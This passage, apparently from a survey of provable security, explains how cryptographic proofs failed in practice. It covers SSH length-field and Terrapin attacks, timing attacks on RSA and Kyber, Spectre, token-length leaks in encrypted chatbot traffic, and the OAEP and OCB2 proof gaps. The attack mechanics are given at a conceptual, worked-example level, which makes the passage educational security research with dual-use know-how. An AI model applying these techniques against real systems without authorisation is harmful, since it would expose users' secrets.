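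Albrecht and colleagues tested this against an OpenSSH server on a virtual network. They altered the server so that about one length in four passed the first check, and then recovered 32 bits reliably. Against the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 bits in the time they had.

Each failed attempt ends the connection, so OpenSSH's developers did not think the problem justified an emergency release. Their advisory estimated that an attacker would need about 11,356 broken connections before she was likely to recover 14 bits, and a person at a keyboard would surely notice. They were more concerned about automated clients that reconnect indefinitely. At ten connections a second, such a client might leak 44 bits an hour. Albrecht and colleagues calculated that if a client sends the same secret in the same position each time, a careful attacker can recover 32 bits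 of it in at most 2^14 + 2^4 = 16,400 connections. The attack is modest in practice, but a protocol with chosen-ciphertext security should not leak a password even to a patient attacker.

### Why the theorem is still true

The attack also works on SSH-$NPC, assuming someone adds it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. SSH-$NPC is easier to attack in one respect, because the sender transmits the random starting value with each packet, so an attacker can choose her own.

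She can use this to win an indistinguishability game every time. She submits two messages with the same first block. The second block begins with 32 zeros in one message and with a plausible packet length in the other. When she receives the encryption of one of them, she sends the two encrypted message blocks back as a new packet. The server treats the first as a starting value and decrypts the second to the second block of the original message. If that block begins with zeros, the length is too small and the server closes the connection. Otherwise the server waits for more data. She only has to see whether the connection closes, so giving all errors the same message doesn't stop her.

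This adversary would fail in the 2002 game because she would have to submit a complete ciphertext, and the challenger would return the same error symbol in both cases. Under the proof's assumptions, no efficient adversary wins that game against SSH-$NPC, but an efficient adversary can distinguish messages with certainty when SSH-$NPC runs on a network. The proof applies to a simplified system in which decryption happens in one step.

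This kind of failure is a model mismatch, in which the system in the proof differs from the system in use in a way that matters to an attacker. With a false theorem, such as the one about OAEP, the argument itself has a gap that a careful reader could find without looking at an implementation. The SSH proof left out the length field, so someone had to compare the model with the standard and the code to find the omission.

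People can easily leave out this mismatch when they summarise a result. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) wrote in a draft internet standard that if an SSH application adopted their modifications, its "symmetric cryptographic portion" would "provably resist" chosen-ciphertext attacks, among others. The theorem was about a model of such an application. The draft led to the standard for counter mode in SSH, and counter mode resists the 2009 attack. The old proof doesn't explain that resistance, since it applied equally to SSH-$NPC.

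### Putting the length field into the model

After the attack, the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure recommended counter mode, and OpenSSH 5.2 made it the preferred choice. Paterson and Watson then supplied the missing proof in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010). In their game, the adversary can send any number of bytes at a time. The challenger stores them in a buffer, decrypts the length field as soon as the first block is complete, and waits for the rest of the packet. It also returns different errors for a bad length, a bad tag and bad padding. The adversary can therefore do everything the 2009 attack required.

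Paterson and Watson proved that her advantage against SSH-CTR is at most

2·Adv(forging a tag) + 2·Adv(telling the cipher from a random function) + 4·Adv(telling the tags from random)

provided that she asks for no more than 2^32 encryptions and starts no more than 2^32 decryptions. If the cipher and the tagging algorithm are good, all three terms are tiny. The gain in realism came at the expense of generality. The model includes the exact length checks that OpenSSH performs, and Paterson and Watson list it as a drawback that their results are now specific to OpenSSH.

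Many servers never received the repair. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were probably still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. Another 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a smaller implementation common on routers and similar devices, were vulnerable to a variant of it. About 20,000 servers had OpenSSH's patch but still preferred CBC mode, which left them open to a new attack that measured response times instead of counting bytes.

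The same 2016 paper gave proofs for three newer encryption modes, based on detailed descriptions of OpenSSH's code. One of the modes was ChaCha20-Poly1305, which OpenSSH had made its default the year before. The proofs cover secrecy and integrity against adversaries who deliver ciphertexts in fragments. The paper also reports that none of the modes examined, old or new, hides packet boundaries from an attacker who can tamper with traffic, even though designers had encrypted the length field for that purpose.

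### Terrapin: an attack across the handshake

All of these proofs begin after the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two computers agree on keys. Cryptographers often analyse a handshake and the encryption that follows it separately, then use a general theorem to show that the combination is secure. Stebila (2018), in *Provable security of Internet cryptography protocols*, lists SSH among the protocols for which this approach doesn't work, because they use the session key during the handshake.

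In 2023, Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk of Ruhr University Bochum found the Terrapin attack, which exploits a different connection between the two parts. SSH numbers packets from the start of the connection and did not restart the count when encryption began. Suppose a server sends three handshake packets, numbered 0, 1 and 2, so that its first encrypted packet is number 3. During the unencrypted handshake, an attacker who controls the network inserts an extra packet of a type that SSH clients accept and ignore. The client has now received four packets, so its count for the next packet is 4. The attacker then deletes the server's packet 3. When packet 4 arrives, the client's count matches, the tag is correct, and neither side detects that a packet is missing.

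The handshake doesn't expose the insertion, because the server's signature covers only certain parts of the exchange. The attacker can't read anything this way, but can delete the first encrypted packet, which often lists optional features the server supports. Without that list, a client may fall back to weaker signature algorithms when logging in, or switch off a defence OpenSSH had recently added against keystroke-timing attacks.

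ChaCha20-Poly1305 was among the vulnerable modes, even though the 2016 paper had proved its integrity. The proof assumed that both ends of the encrypted channel start with matching packet counts, in which case nobody can delete a packet unnoticed. Terrapin makes the counts differ before the channel opens. The 2010 and 2016 models had added the feature that the 2009 attack exploited, but adding it did not reveal the next omission.

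Bäumer and colleagues' internet scan found that more than 70% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode and more than half preferred one. SSH developers responded with an extension called strict key exchange. It ends the connection if an unexpected packet arrives during the initial handshake, and it resets the packet numbers to zero when encryption begins. Both computers need the update, so a patched server is still exposed when an old client connects.

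### Omitted details in other proofs

Jean Paul Degabriele, Paterson and Watson argued in a 2011 article, *Provable Security in the Real World*, that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks outside the scope of their formal analyses. The model of SSH-$NPC omitted a 4-byte field and the order in which a server handles it. As a result, an adversary with negligible advantage in the model had an advantage of essentially 1 on the network.

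An omission can also turn out to be harmless. HMAC is a widely used method of computing tags from a hash function. Cryptographers had proved that its outputs look random to anyone without the key, but only for keys exactly as long as one block of the hash function, which is 512 bits for SHA-256. Backendal and Haller (2024), in *Thriving in Between Theory and Practice*, point out that TLS 1.3, the current protocol for protecting web connections, uses 256-bit keys. In some steps it also puts a secret where HMAC expects the message. Published analyses of at least five protocols assumed that HMAC was secure when used in these ways, but nobody had proved it until 2023. Users had been relying on an unproved guarantee, but the new proof showed that the practice was sound.

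Users of messaging apps face a larger version of the problem. Cohn-Gordon and Cremers (2017), in *Mind the Gap*, compare what people might expect from the apps with what cryptographers have proved about them. They attribute the differences to doubtful technical assumptions, compromises made for reliability, and features that the analyses leave out. They ask researchers to state the restrictions of their analyses more openly, arguing that restrictions are easier to remove when people understand them. If the 2002 SSH analysis had plainly stated that its model treated each packet as arriving whole, implementers would at least have known to check what happens when packets arrive in pieces.

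## Side channels: attacks on what the definition leaves out

The SSH proof left out a 4-byte length field, and cryptographers could repair the proof by adding the field to the model. The games described so far also leave out everything physical about computation. In a chosen-ciphertext game, the adversary submits a ciphertext, and the challenger returns a message or an error. A real server also takes time to reply, uses power and sends packets of particular sizes. If the time, power or packet size depends on a secret, an attacker who measures it has a side channel.

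The formal syntax of an encryption scheme leaves out how its algorithms are implemented. It treats decryption as a function from keys and ciphertexts to messages, so two programs that compute the same function count as the same scheme. Suppose a program paused for a second on its kth request whenever bit k of the secret key was 1. It would return the same messages as a program without the pauses, and every theorem about the scheme would apply to both, but anyone who timed its responses could read the key. Ordinary optimizations can unintentionally have a similar effect.

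### Reading a key from running times

Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed how to recover secret exponents this way. RSA decryption and Diffie–Hellman key exchange both raise a known number y to a secret power x modulo n. Programs commonly do this by square-and-multiply. They start with 1 and go through the binary digits of x from left to right, multiplying by y if the digit is 1 and then squaring. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, with y = 2 and n = 77, the steps are:

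| Bit of x | Multiply by y | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2² = 4 |
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8² = 64 |
| 0 | skipped | 64² = 4,096, which is 15 mod 77 |
| 1 | 15 × 2 = 30 | not needed |

The result, 30, is 2^13 mod 77. The program skips a multiplication for every 0 bit in the exponent, so the total time roughly indicates how many bits are 1. Knowing that number leaves only a few candidates for a four-bit exponent, but a vast number for exponents of the length used in practice.

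Kocher found the individual bits by using the fact that multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. The attacker records many values of y and how long the victim took with each. Suppose she already knows that the first two bits are 1. She can then repeat the victim's first steps for every y, which gives 64 when y is 2. She can also work out how long the next multiplication, 64 × 2 in this case, would take on the victim's machine, but she doesn't know whether the victim performed it.

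To find out, she subtracts the predicted time of that multiplication from each recorded time. If the victim did multiply, this removes one source of variation, and the remaining times vary less. If the victim skipped the step, she has subtracted unrelated numbers, and the times vary more. In Kocher's measurements, the time for one multiplication had a standard deviation of about 12 microseconds, which gives a variance of about 144. In the example, once she has removed the steps she knows, one squaring and one multiplication remain, with a total variance of about 288. Subtracting a multiplication that never happened raises this to 432, so the third bit is 0. She then removes the squaring, which happens either way, and 144 remains. Subtracting the predicted time for 15 × 2 brings the variance close to zero, so the last bit is 1.

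A real exponentiation has hundreds of other steps. In the software Kocher tested, a whole exponentiation took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 235, which makes the 12 microseconds hard to detect. With 250 timings, he could still tell a right guess from a wrong one 88.5% of the time. The attacker can also detect her mistakes, because after a wrong guess all her predictions are wrong and the variance stops shrinking. Because she works out the exponent piece by piece, the number of timings she needs grows only in proportion to the length of the key, whereas each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key.

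Adding random delays doesn't help much, because the attacker can average them out. Kocher calculated that if 1,000 measurements break a system, random delays a hundred times as variable as the system's own timing would raise the number to about 10 million. Few attackers could collect that many, but cryptographers usually want a much larger margin. Performing every multiplication and discarding the unneeded results isn't enough either, because the time taken by later squarings still varies.

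Kocher recommended blinding, in which the server disguises each input before working on it. With RSA, the server picks a fresh random number r, multiplies the ciphertext by r^e mod N, where e is the public exponent, decrypts the product, and divides the result by r. The attacker doesn't know r, so she can't predict any of the steps in the decryption. The chosen-ciphertext attack on the encrypted vote used the same arithmetic. He pointed out that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, since someone could still design an exponentiation program whose overall running times revealed the exponent.

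### A web server half a mile away

In 2003, Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, used a timing attack to recover a 1,024-bit private key from a web server running OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source SSL library. Many people had believed that timing attacks threatened only simple devices such as smartcards, because other processes on a busy server would hide the timing differences and common RSA software used optimizations that defeated Kocher's original method.

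OpenSSL saved time by decrypting separately modulo the two secret prime factors of N. Brumley and Boneh looked for the smaller factor, q. Two of OpenSSL's shortcuts take more or less time depending on how the ciphertext compares with q. Their effects partly cancel, but one usually outweighs the other, so decrypting a number just below q takes a measurably different time from decrypting one just above it.

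An attacker can therefore find q one binary digit at a time. Suppose q is 13 (1101 in binary), and she knows only that it has four digits and starts with 1. She times the decryption of 1000 (8) and 1100 (12). Both are below 13, so the times are similar, and she concludes that the second digit is 1. She then tries 1100 and 1110 (14). 13 lies between them, so the times differ, and she concludes that the third digit is 0. For a real key, she needs only the first half of the digits, because a known algorithm can then compute the rest.

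For each of 256 digits, Brumley and Boneh timed two groups of 400 neighbouring numbers, timing each number seven times. A typical attack took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours. It worked even when the server was in a different building, half a mile away and behind three routers. The server rejected the queries as badly formatted, but the attackers only needed to know when the rejection arrived. The attack doesn't depend on the padding, so a padding scheme with a security proof would not have stopped it.

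Testing for such leaks is unreliable. When Brumley and Boneh added six no-op instructions to a test program, the timing difference for one of the digits changed sign. A developer who finds no leak in one build therefore learns little about the next. OpenSSL already included blinding, which defeats the attack but reduces speed by 2% to 10%, and its developers had left it off by default. They and the developers of several other libraries switched it on after this work.

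### Chatbot replies and the length exception

Some side channels don't require the attacker to send anything. Semantic security allows encryption to reveal the length of a message. The length of one long message reveals little, but chatbots usually send their replies in small pieces so that users can start reading early. Many services send each token, a word or part of a word, as soon as the language model generates it. TLS encrypts each piece and adds a fixed number of bytes, so anyone watching the network can work out the length of each piece. If a reply begins "Money laundering is illegal" and every word travels separately with the space before it, those lengths are 5, 11, 3 and 8 characters.

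In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use such patterns to identify the topic of a conversation. They asked each of 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each phrasing 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions. They kept 20 of the phrasings for testing, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing the replies to particular wordings.

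The classifiers' scores combine precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest result was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic.

Few people ask a chatbot about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one unrelated conversation in 50,000 while finding that 20%, half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms, and 11,716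 unrelated questions are too few to detect such a low error rate. The experiment shows convincingly that the traffic reveals the topic, but it doesn't establish how well mass surveillance would work.

None of the defences McDonald and Bar Or tried removed the leak. On versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that was especially hard to protect, adding random padding to each token lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five or injecting fake packets had a similarly modest effect, though grouping worked much better on most other models they tried. They think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed fixes before the paper came out, but some other providers declined to. *NetEcho* (2025), by contrast, examines seven ways of deploying chatbots, finds the existing defences ineffective, and describes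 an attack that reconstructs both prompts and replies with an average success rate of 95%.

These attacks don't contradict any theorem about TLS, because the definition excluded length from the start. The designers of streaming chatbots then sent messages whose lengths carried a lot of information. They could fix this almost completely by sending packets of constant size at a constant rate, but replies would be slower and use more bandwidth.

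### Constant-time code and KyberSlash

For secrets inside a program, the standard remedy is constant-time code. Such a program may still take longer on a longer message, but its secrets never affect which instructions it runs, which memory addresses it uses, or what it feeds to an instruction whose duration varies. In square-and-multiply, a constant-time program with current value s and secret bit b could always compute s·y, and then set the new value to

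b·(s·y) + (1 − b)·s

which is s·y if b is 1 and s if b is 0. It would also need multiplication and squaring routines that take the same time for all inputs.

Kyber lets two computers agree on a key that should withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST has standardized it as ML-KEM. Its official reference code was written to be constant-time, meaning that its running time should not depend on secret data. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) still recovered secret keys from how long the code took to run.

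The problem was that the code divided secret numbers by 3,329, a constant in Kyber, and processors divide some numbers faster than others. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually replace division by a constant with multiplication, so a programmer could reasonably expect that here. But gcc, a popular compiler, generally leaves the division in when programmers set it to make a program as small as possible, as they often do for small devices.

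On a Raspberry Pi 2, the division takes 20 processor cycles longer once the numerator reaches 3,329. During decryption, Kyber computes numbers t from the ciphertext and the key, and divides 2t + 1,664 by 3,329. The division is therefore slow if t is at least 833. The attacker constructs a ciphertext for which one of these numbers is

t = 208 − 72s

where s is an entry of the secret key, a whole number from −3 to 3. If s is 2, t is 64 and the division is fast. For smaller values of s, t rises to at most 424, which is still fast. But if s is 3, t is −8. Kyber calculates modulo 3,329, so this becomes 3,321, and the division is slow. A slow reply thus tells the attacker that the entry is 3. If she uses 107 instead of 72, the division is slow for both 2 and 3, and further ciphertexts pin down the remaining values and entries. After filtering out the noise in real timings, Bernstein and colleagues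 recovered the whole key in ten out of ten trials, each of which took between two and four hours.

A second division leaked the key much faster. To achieve chosen-ciphertext security, Kyber re-encrypts each decrypted message and compares the result with the original ciphertext. If they differ, it outputs a random-looking key, so an adversary in the game can't tell what her malformed ciphertext decrypted to. But the re-encryption also divides by 3,329, and the time this takes depends on the decrypted message. On a real device, timing this step therefore reveals the information it hides in the game. On a common Arm microcontroller, the attack took about four minutes and 6,144 ciphertexts when the chip reported its own timings, and about 20 minutes when a second device measured them. It succeeded in all ten trials with each method. The maintainers of the affected libraries quickly fixed the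 code.

Some members of the team had discovered the first flaw while formally verifying another implementation of ML-KEM. They labelled every value in the program as secret or public and ran a type checker, which rejects code that breaks the rules for those labels. One rule forbids dividing secret values, so the checker flagged the first division. It missed the second because the researchers had labelled ciphertexts as public. That label is correct for ciphertexts sent over the network, but the one that Kyber recomputes during decryption has to stay secret. After they corrected the label, the checker flagged the second division too.

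Even with correct labels, the guarantee covers only the source code, and a compiler can introduce leaks later. Bernstein and colleagues therefore also modified Valgrind, a tool that monitors a program as it runs, to report divisions of secret values. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations in 87 minutes and found similar divisions in New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber, although these may not be exploitable. Valgrind examines the compiled program, but only one build of it and only the paths the program takes during the run. Both methods also require someone to decide which instructions are safe. Multiplication usually is, but its duration varies on some embedded processors.

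### Spectre: a correct processor that leaks

Processor makers also verify their designs mathematically, and have done so extensively since the 1990s, when Intel sold a chip that got some divisions wrong. They check a design against its instruction set, which specifies what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. In 2018, researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that work even on processors that meet this specification.

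Suppose a program has a list of 16 entries and checks that a requested position is below 16 before reading it. The check may take a while, so the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. An attacker makes many valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then asks for position 5,000, which holds a secret byte. The processor reads the byte, say 75, and then follows the program's next instruction, which looks up entry 75 in a second table. When the check fails, the processor undoes the effects of both reads on the registers and memory, but entry 75 is still in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry of the table and learns that the secret byte is 75 because that entry loads fastest.

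The verified model left out timing. A read in the model returns the same value whether or not the data is in the cache, so the cache made no difference to the theorem. The people who modelled SSH had overlooked a field that was in the standard, but the designers of instruction sets leave timing out deliberately, so that new processors can be faster without breaking existing programs. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) argues that these leaks are "not mere bugs" but lie at the foundation of optimization. A cache is useful because it makes some reads faster than others, and the attacker measures that difference.

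Researchers have since built models that include speculation and caches. *A Formal Model of Cache Speculation Side-Channels* (Marinas, 2020) describes one from the chip designer Arm. It tests whether a processor's specification guarantees security for every possible program, and it covers both Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown. Other researchers have extended the definition of constant-time code by letting the adversary control the processor's guesses. Researchers have already used such models to find new potential vulnerabilities, but each model covers only the internal components its designers included.

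### Putting leakage into the definition

Constant-time code makes a real machine behave more like the challenger in the game. Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin's *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004) instead proposed changing the game so that the adversary also sees what the device leaks while it computes. The leakage has to be limited, since no scheme is secure if the device leaks its entire key. The paper's main axiom was that only computation leaks information, so data that the device is storing but not using stays hidden.

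Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak used this axiom in *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2008) to construct a stream cipher, which produces random-looking bits in rounds and updates its secret state each time. In their game, the adversary chooses an efficiently computable function with at most λ bits of output before each round, and she learns its value on the part of the state that the round uses. Because she can choose any such function, the definition needs no list of side channels. Over many rounds she can learn far more bits than the key contains, but the cipher keeps changing its state, and its future output still looks random to her.

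The proof depends heavily on the axiom. Suppose the adversary could apply her functions to the whole state, which is 128 bits long. The present state determines all future states, so in the first round she could choose a function that computes the state 128 rounds ahead and returns its first bit. In the next round she could ask for the second bit of that state, and so on. By the time the cipher reached that state, she would know all of it, having learned only one bit per round. Dziembowski and Pietrzak prevent this by splitting the secret state into two parts and using them alternately, so that no function receives enough of the state to compute future states.

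The theorem applies to a particular chip only if the chip leaks at most λ bits per round about the part of the state it is using, and nothing about the rest. A recording of a chip's power use can contain thousands of measurements, which is much more than λ bits, so an engineer has to argue that little of it is useful. The part of the state that is not in use can leak too. Also in 2008, researchers showed that memory chips keep their contents briefly after a computer loses power, which let them read keys that no program was using. Spectre causes a different problem, because the processor computes on data that the program would never have accessed.

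Putting leakage into the definition therefore moves the gap to an assumption about hardware. This is still an improvement, because "this chip multiplies all numbers in the same time" is a much narrower claim than "physical effects don't matter", and people can test it. Bernstein and colleagues, for example, timed the division of every possible 32-bit number by 3,329 on one Arm microcontroller. Reductions help in a similar way by replacing trust in many protocols with trust in a few well-studied problems. But timing has to be checked again for each chip, whereas factoring is the same problem on every computer. On two other Arm processors, the team found that division slowed down at significantly different inputs.

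## OAEP: a security proof accepted for seven years and then found false

The theorem about SSH was true but described a simplified protocol. The proof for OAEP (Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding), a method of preparing a message for RSA encryption, used a sound definition but contained a gap. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway claimed in *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* that OAEP achieves chosen-ciphertext security. After Bleichenbacher broke the older PKCS #1 padding in 1998, RSA with OAEP became what Pointcheval (2002), in *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA*, calls its "natural successor". In 2001 Victor Shoup, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that nobody had proved the claim.

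### What OAEP does to a message

Practitioners wanted encryption to take one RSA operation and to produce a ciphertext no longer than the RSA modulus. OAEP achieves this with two hash functions, G and H, which are public programs that turn a string into a random-looking string of fixed length. To encrypt a message x, the sender adds some zeros to the end, picks a random string r, and computes

s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by zeros)

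t = H(s) ⊕ r

The sender then applies RSA to s and t joined together.

Suppose the message is 1011, padded with two zeros to 101100, and r is 0110. If G(0110) is 011010, then s = 011010 ⊕ 101100 = 110110. If H(110110) is 1010, then t = 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. The receiver undoes RSA to get s and t, computes H(s) ⊕ t to recover r, and then computes G(r) ⊕ s, which is 101100. The receiver accepts the message 1011 because this result ends in two zeros, and would otherwise reject the ciphertext.

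An eavesdropper who is missing even part of s can't compute H(s). She therefore doesn't know r, can't compute G(r), and learns nothing about the message. The zeros are meant to stop people from making up ciphertexts. With 128 of them, as in Bellare and Rogaway's sample version, a made-up ciphertext would pass the check with probability about 2^-128.

### The random oracle model

This reasoning assumes that nobody can predict anything about G(r) or H(s) without computing it. Bellare and Rogaway made the assumption precise with the random oracle model, which they had introduced the year before. The model replaces each hash function with a function chosen at random from all those with the same input and output lengths. Nobody has a program for this function, so everyone, including the adversary, has to ask the challenger for each value.

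The random oracle model makes proofs easier because the hash of an input is completely random until someone queries it, and because a reduction that plays the challenger has access to every query the adversary makes. But a real hash function is a fixed program that an attacker can study, so a proof in the model doesn't guarantee security in practice. In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup still considers such proofs good engineering when the schemes that don't need the model are too slow to use.

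Bellare and Rogaway proved in this model that OAEP is semantically secure if the underlying trapdoor function is hard to invert. They also proved that it is "plaintext-aware", meaning roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. They added that plaintext awareness implies chosen-ciphertext security, and wrote, "We omit proofs of this, but the intuition is quite clear". The intuition was that decryptions can't help an adversary who already knows what her ciphertexts contain.

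### The missing step

A reduction has to answer the adversary's decryption requests without the secret key. In Bellare and Rogaway's argument, it keeps a list of the values she has asked G and H about. When she submits a ciphertext, the reduction checks whether any pair of r and s on the list produces it. If none does, the reduction rejects the ciphertext, because she could hardly have made a valid one without asking for G(r) and H(s).

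This works until the adversary receives the challenge ciphertext. The challenger used a value G(r) to make it, and the adversary may be able to reuse that value without querying G for it. Shoup showed how with a specially chosen trapdoor function that leaves s readable and scrambles only t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden t without learning their values. The function can still be hard to invert, since t stays secret, so Bellare and Rogaway's claim should cover it.

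In the example above, the adversary would see s = 110110 and could attack as follows:

1. She flips the fourth bit of s, which gives 110010.
2. She asks for H of both strings. Say the answers are 1010 and 0011, which differ in the first and last bits.
3. She flips the first and last bits of the hidden t, which changes it from 1100 to 0101.
4. She asks for the decryption of the result. The receiver computes 0011 ⊕ 0101 = 0110, the original r, and then G(0110) ⊕ 110010 = 101000. The two zeros are in place, so the receiver returns 1010.
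5. She flips the fourth bit back and has the original message, 1011.

She never asked for G(0110), so the reduction would have rejected a ciphertext that a real receiver accepts.

Shoup didn't know how to construct such a function. He proved that one exists in a hypothetical world where everyone can consult a certain extra oracle. This rules out any standard reduction, because a standard reduction would work in that world too. RSA is fairly close to being such a function, since anyone can multiply the number inside an RSA ciphertext by a chosen factor. If OAEP combined H(s) and r by multiplication instead of XOR, it would be insecure with RSA. Shoup stressed that he had not found an attack on RSA-OAEP itself.

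A change in the meaning of "plaintext awareness" had helped to hide the gap. In the 1994 definition, the adversary has never seen anyone else's ciphertext. In 1998 Bellare, Rogaway and two colleagues published a stronger definition, proved that it implies chosen-ciphertext security, and described OAEP as plaintext-aware. Together the two papers seemed to provide a complete proof, but the 1994 paper had established only the weaker property. That property gives security in Naor and Yung's game, where the adversary cannot request decryptions after receiving the challenge.

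### A proof for RSA in particular

Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues soon proved, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, that OAEP has chosen-ciphertext security in the random oracle model if it is hard to recover even s from the ciphertext. Shoup's special function fails this condition because it leaves s visible in the ciphertext.

For RSA, recovering s is about as hard as recovering the whole hidden number m. Suppose a program can find s, which makes up most of m. The reduction runs the program on the ciphertext, and then on a second ciphertext that encrypts m times a known random factor. This gives the leading digits of both numbers. The remaining digits of each form a small number, and these two small numbers satisfy a linear equation modulo N. The equation usually has only one small solution, which a standard algorithm finds quickly.

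This proof gives a weak concrete guarantee. An attack with advantage ε yields a method of inverting RSA that succeeds with probability of only about ε²/4, so an advantage of 2^-20 becomes a success probability of 2^-42. The running time also grows with the square of the number of hash values the attacker computes. If she computes 2^60 of them, the reduction may take more than 2^120 steps, and such a slow method of breaking RSA would be unsurprising if factoring N is faster. Shoup thought that even a more efficient reduction of his own implied nothing meaningful about 1,024-bit RSA.

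That reduction was for OAEP+, a variant in which a hash of r and the message replaces the zeros. An adversary who alters the message can no longer reuse the old r, because she would need a new hash value. But the standard kept OAEP. Shoup observed that RSA-OAEP had turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

### Manger's attack on the standard

Also in 2001, James Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* showed how to read messages encrypted with the standardized version. The attack didn't use the gap Shoup found. The proofs assume the trapdoor function acts on strings of bits, but RSA acts on numbers below the modulus N. To keep the padded message below N, the standard puts a zero byte in front of it. A receiver can therefore reject a ciphertext either because the decrypted number is too large to start with a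 zero byte or because the OAEP check fails. An attacker who can tell which happened learns whether the number was below a known bound.

In a small example, N is 1,003, the bound is 100, and the padded message is 37. As in Bleichenbacher's attack, the attacker can have the receiver decrypt the message multiplied by any factor, and here she learns whether the result is below the bound. Doubling the message gives 74, which is below the bound, but multiplying it by 4 gives 148, which isn't, so the message must lie between 25 and 49. Multiplying it by 28 gives 1,036, or 33 modulo 1,003, which is below the bound. Only 36, 37, 38 and 39 fit all three answers. For a 1,024-bit key, Manger needed about 1,100 queries, compared with about a million for Bleichenbacher.

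The standard warned implementers to give the same error message in both cases. Manger doubted that this would be enough, since a stray full stop, a detailed system log or the response time could reveal the difference. The standard lets a sender attach parameters of any length, and a typical program would hash them only after the number had passed the first check. An attacker could attach ten megabytes, Manger wrote, and "do the attack with a wristwatch". He recommended hashing the parameters before decryption, and a draft of the standard's next version required that timing not reveal which error had occurred.

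### OCB2: proven, standardized and broken

Unlike RSA-OAEP, OCB2 did not survive the discovery that its security proof was false. Rogaway published OCB2, a fast method of authenticated encryption, with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) found in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who sees one encrypted message and knows nearly all of its contents can forge another that the receiver accepts. They confirmed this on OCB2's reference code.

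OCB2 is built on a component called XEX\*, which XORs a secret mask into each block before encrypting it. For most blocks it XORs the mask in again after encryption, but for one kind of block it doesn't. The proof for XEX\* holds only if no mask is used in both ways. In OCB2 the mask depends on a block's position, and the last block of a message is masked only before encryption. The first block of a two-block message is therefore masked before and after encryption, while the only block of a one-block message is masked only before. An attacker can violate the proof's condition by obtaining a two-block ciphertext and submitting a one-block forgery based on it.

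The first attack did not break secrecy. Within weeks, Bertram Poettering found a way to distinguish encrypted messages, and *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) extended the attacks to recover plaintext. Inoue, Iwata, Minematsu and Poettering combined their results in a 2019 paper. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted that OCB3, which Rogaway had been recommending for years, seemed safe. According to Inoue and Minematsu, people had widely believed OCB2 was secure because of its proofs.

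### What are the proofs worth?

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have argued in a series of papers that the theorem–proof style misleads people about practical security. They say that researchers rush papers to meet conference deadlines and that referees often lack the time to check them. Some proofs rest on contrived assumptions that nobody has studied. Others have very loose reductions, but people choose key lengths as if the reductions were tight. A designer might remove a feature because the proof doesn't need it, and so expose the scheme to attacks that the model doesn't cover. Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to drop the phrase "provable security" and give more credit to codebreaking and sound engineering, though they don't object to proofs as such.

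Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called their claims "utterly wrong". He argued that rigorous analysis matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline because attackers choose the conditions after the design is finished, looking for situations the designer didn't expect. The designer's intuition about what usually happens is therefore a poor guide. He thinks the only justifiable assumptions about an adversary concern its computing power.

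Goldreich also explained why cryptographers, who have to assume something anyway, should not simply assume that a scheme is secure. He argued that simple assumptions are easier to judge. Most people find it plausible that some computations are easy to do and hard to reverse. Cryptographers have shown that if such computations exist, then for some hard problems someone can prove a statement without revealing anything except that it is true, which few people would guess is possible.

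The OAEP case supports Goldreich's view that rigour is valuable, because the proof failed at the step Bellare and Rogaway had left to intuition. Koblitz and Menezes are right that publication is weak evidence that anyone has checked a proof. It took seven years for someone to expose an omission that Bellare and Rogaway had stated in their paper, and by then the scheme was an industry standard. Commenting on Lipton's *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the cryptographer Jonathan Katz agreed that proofs are limited but regarded them as an essential first step.

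### Proofs checked by machine

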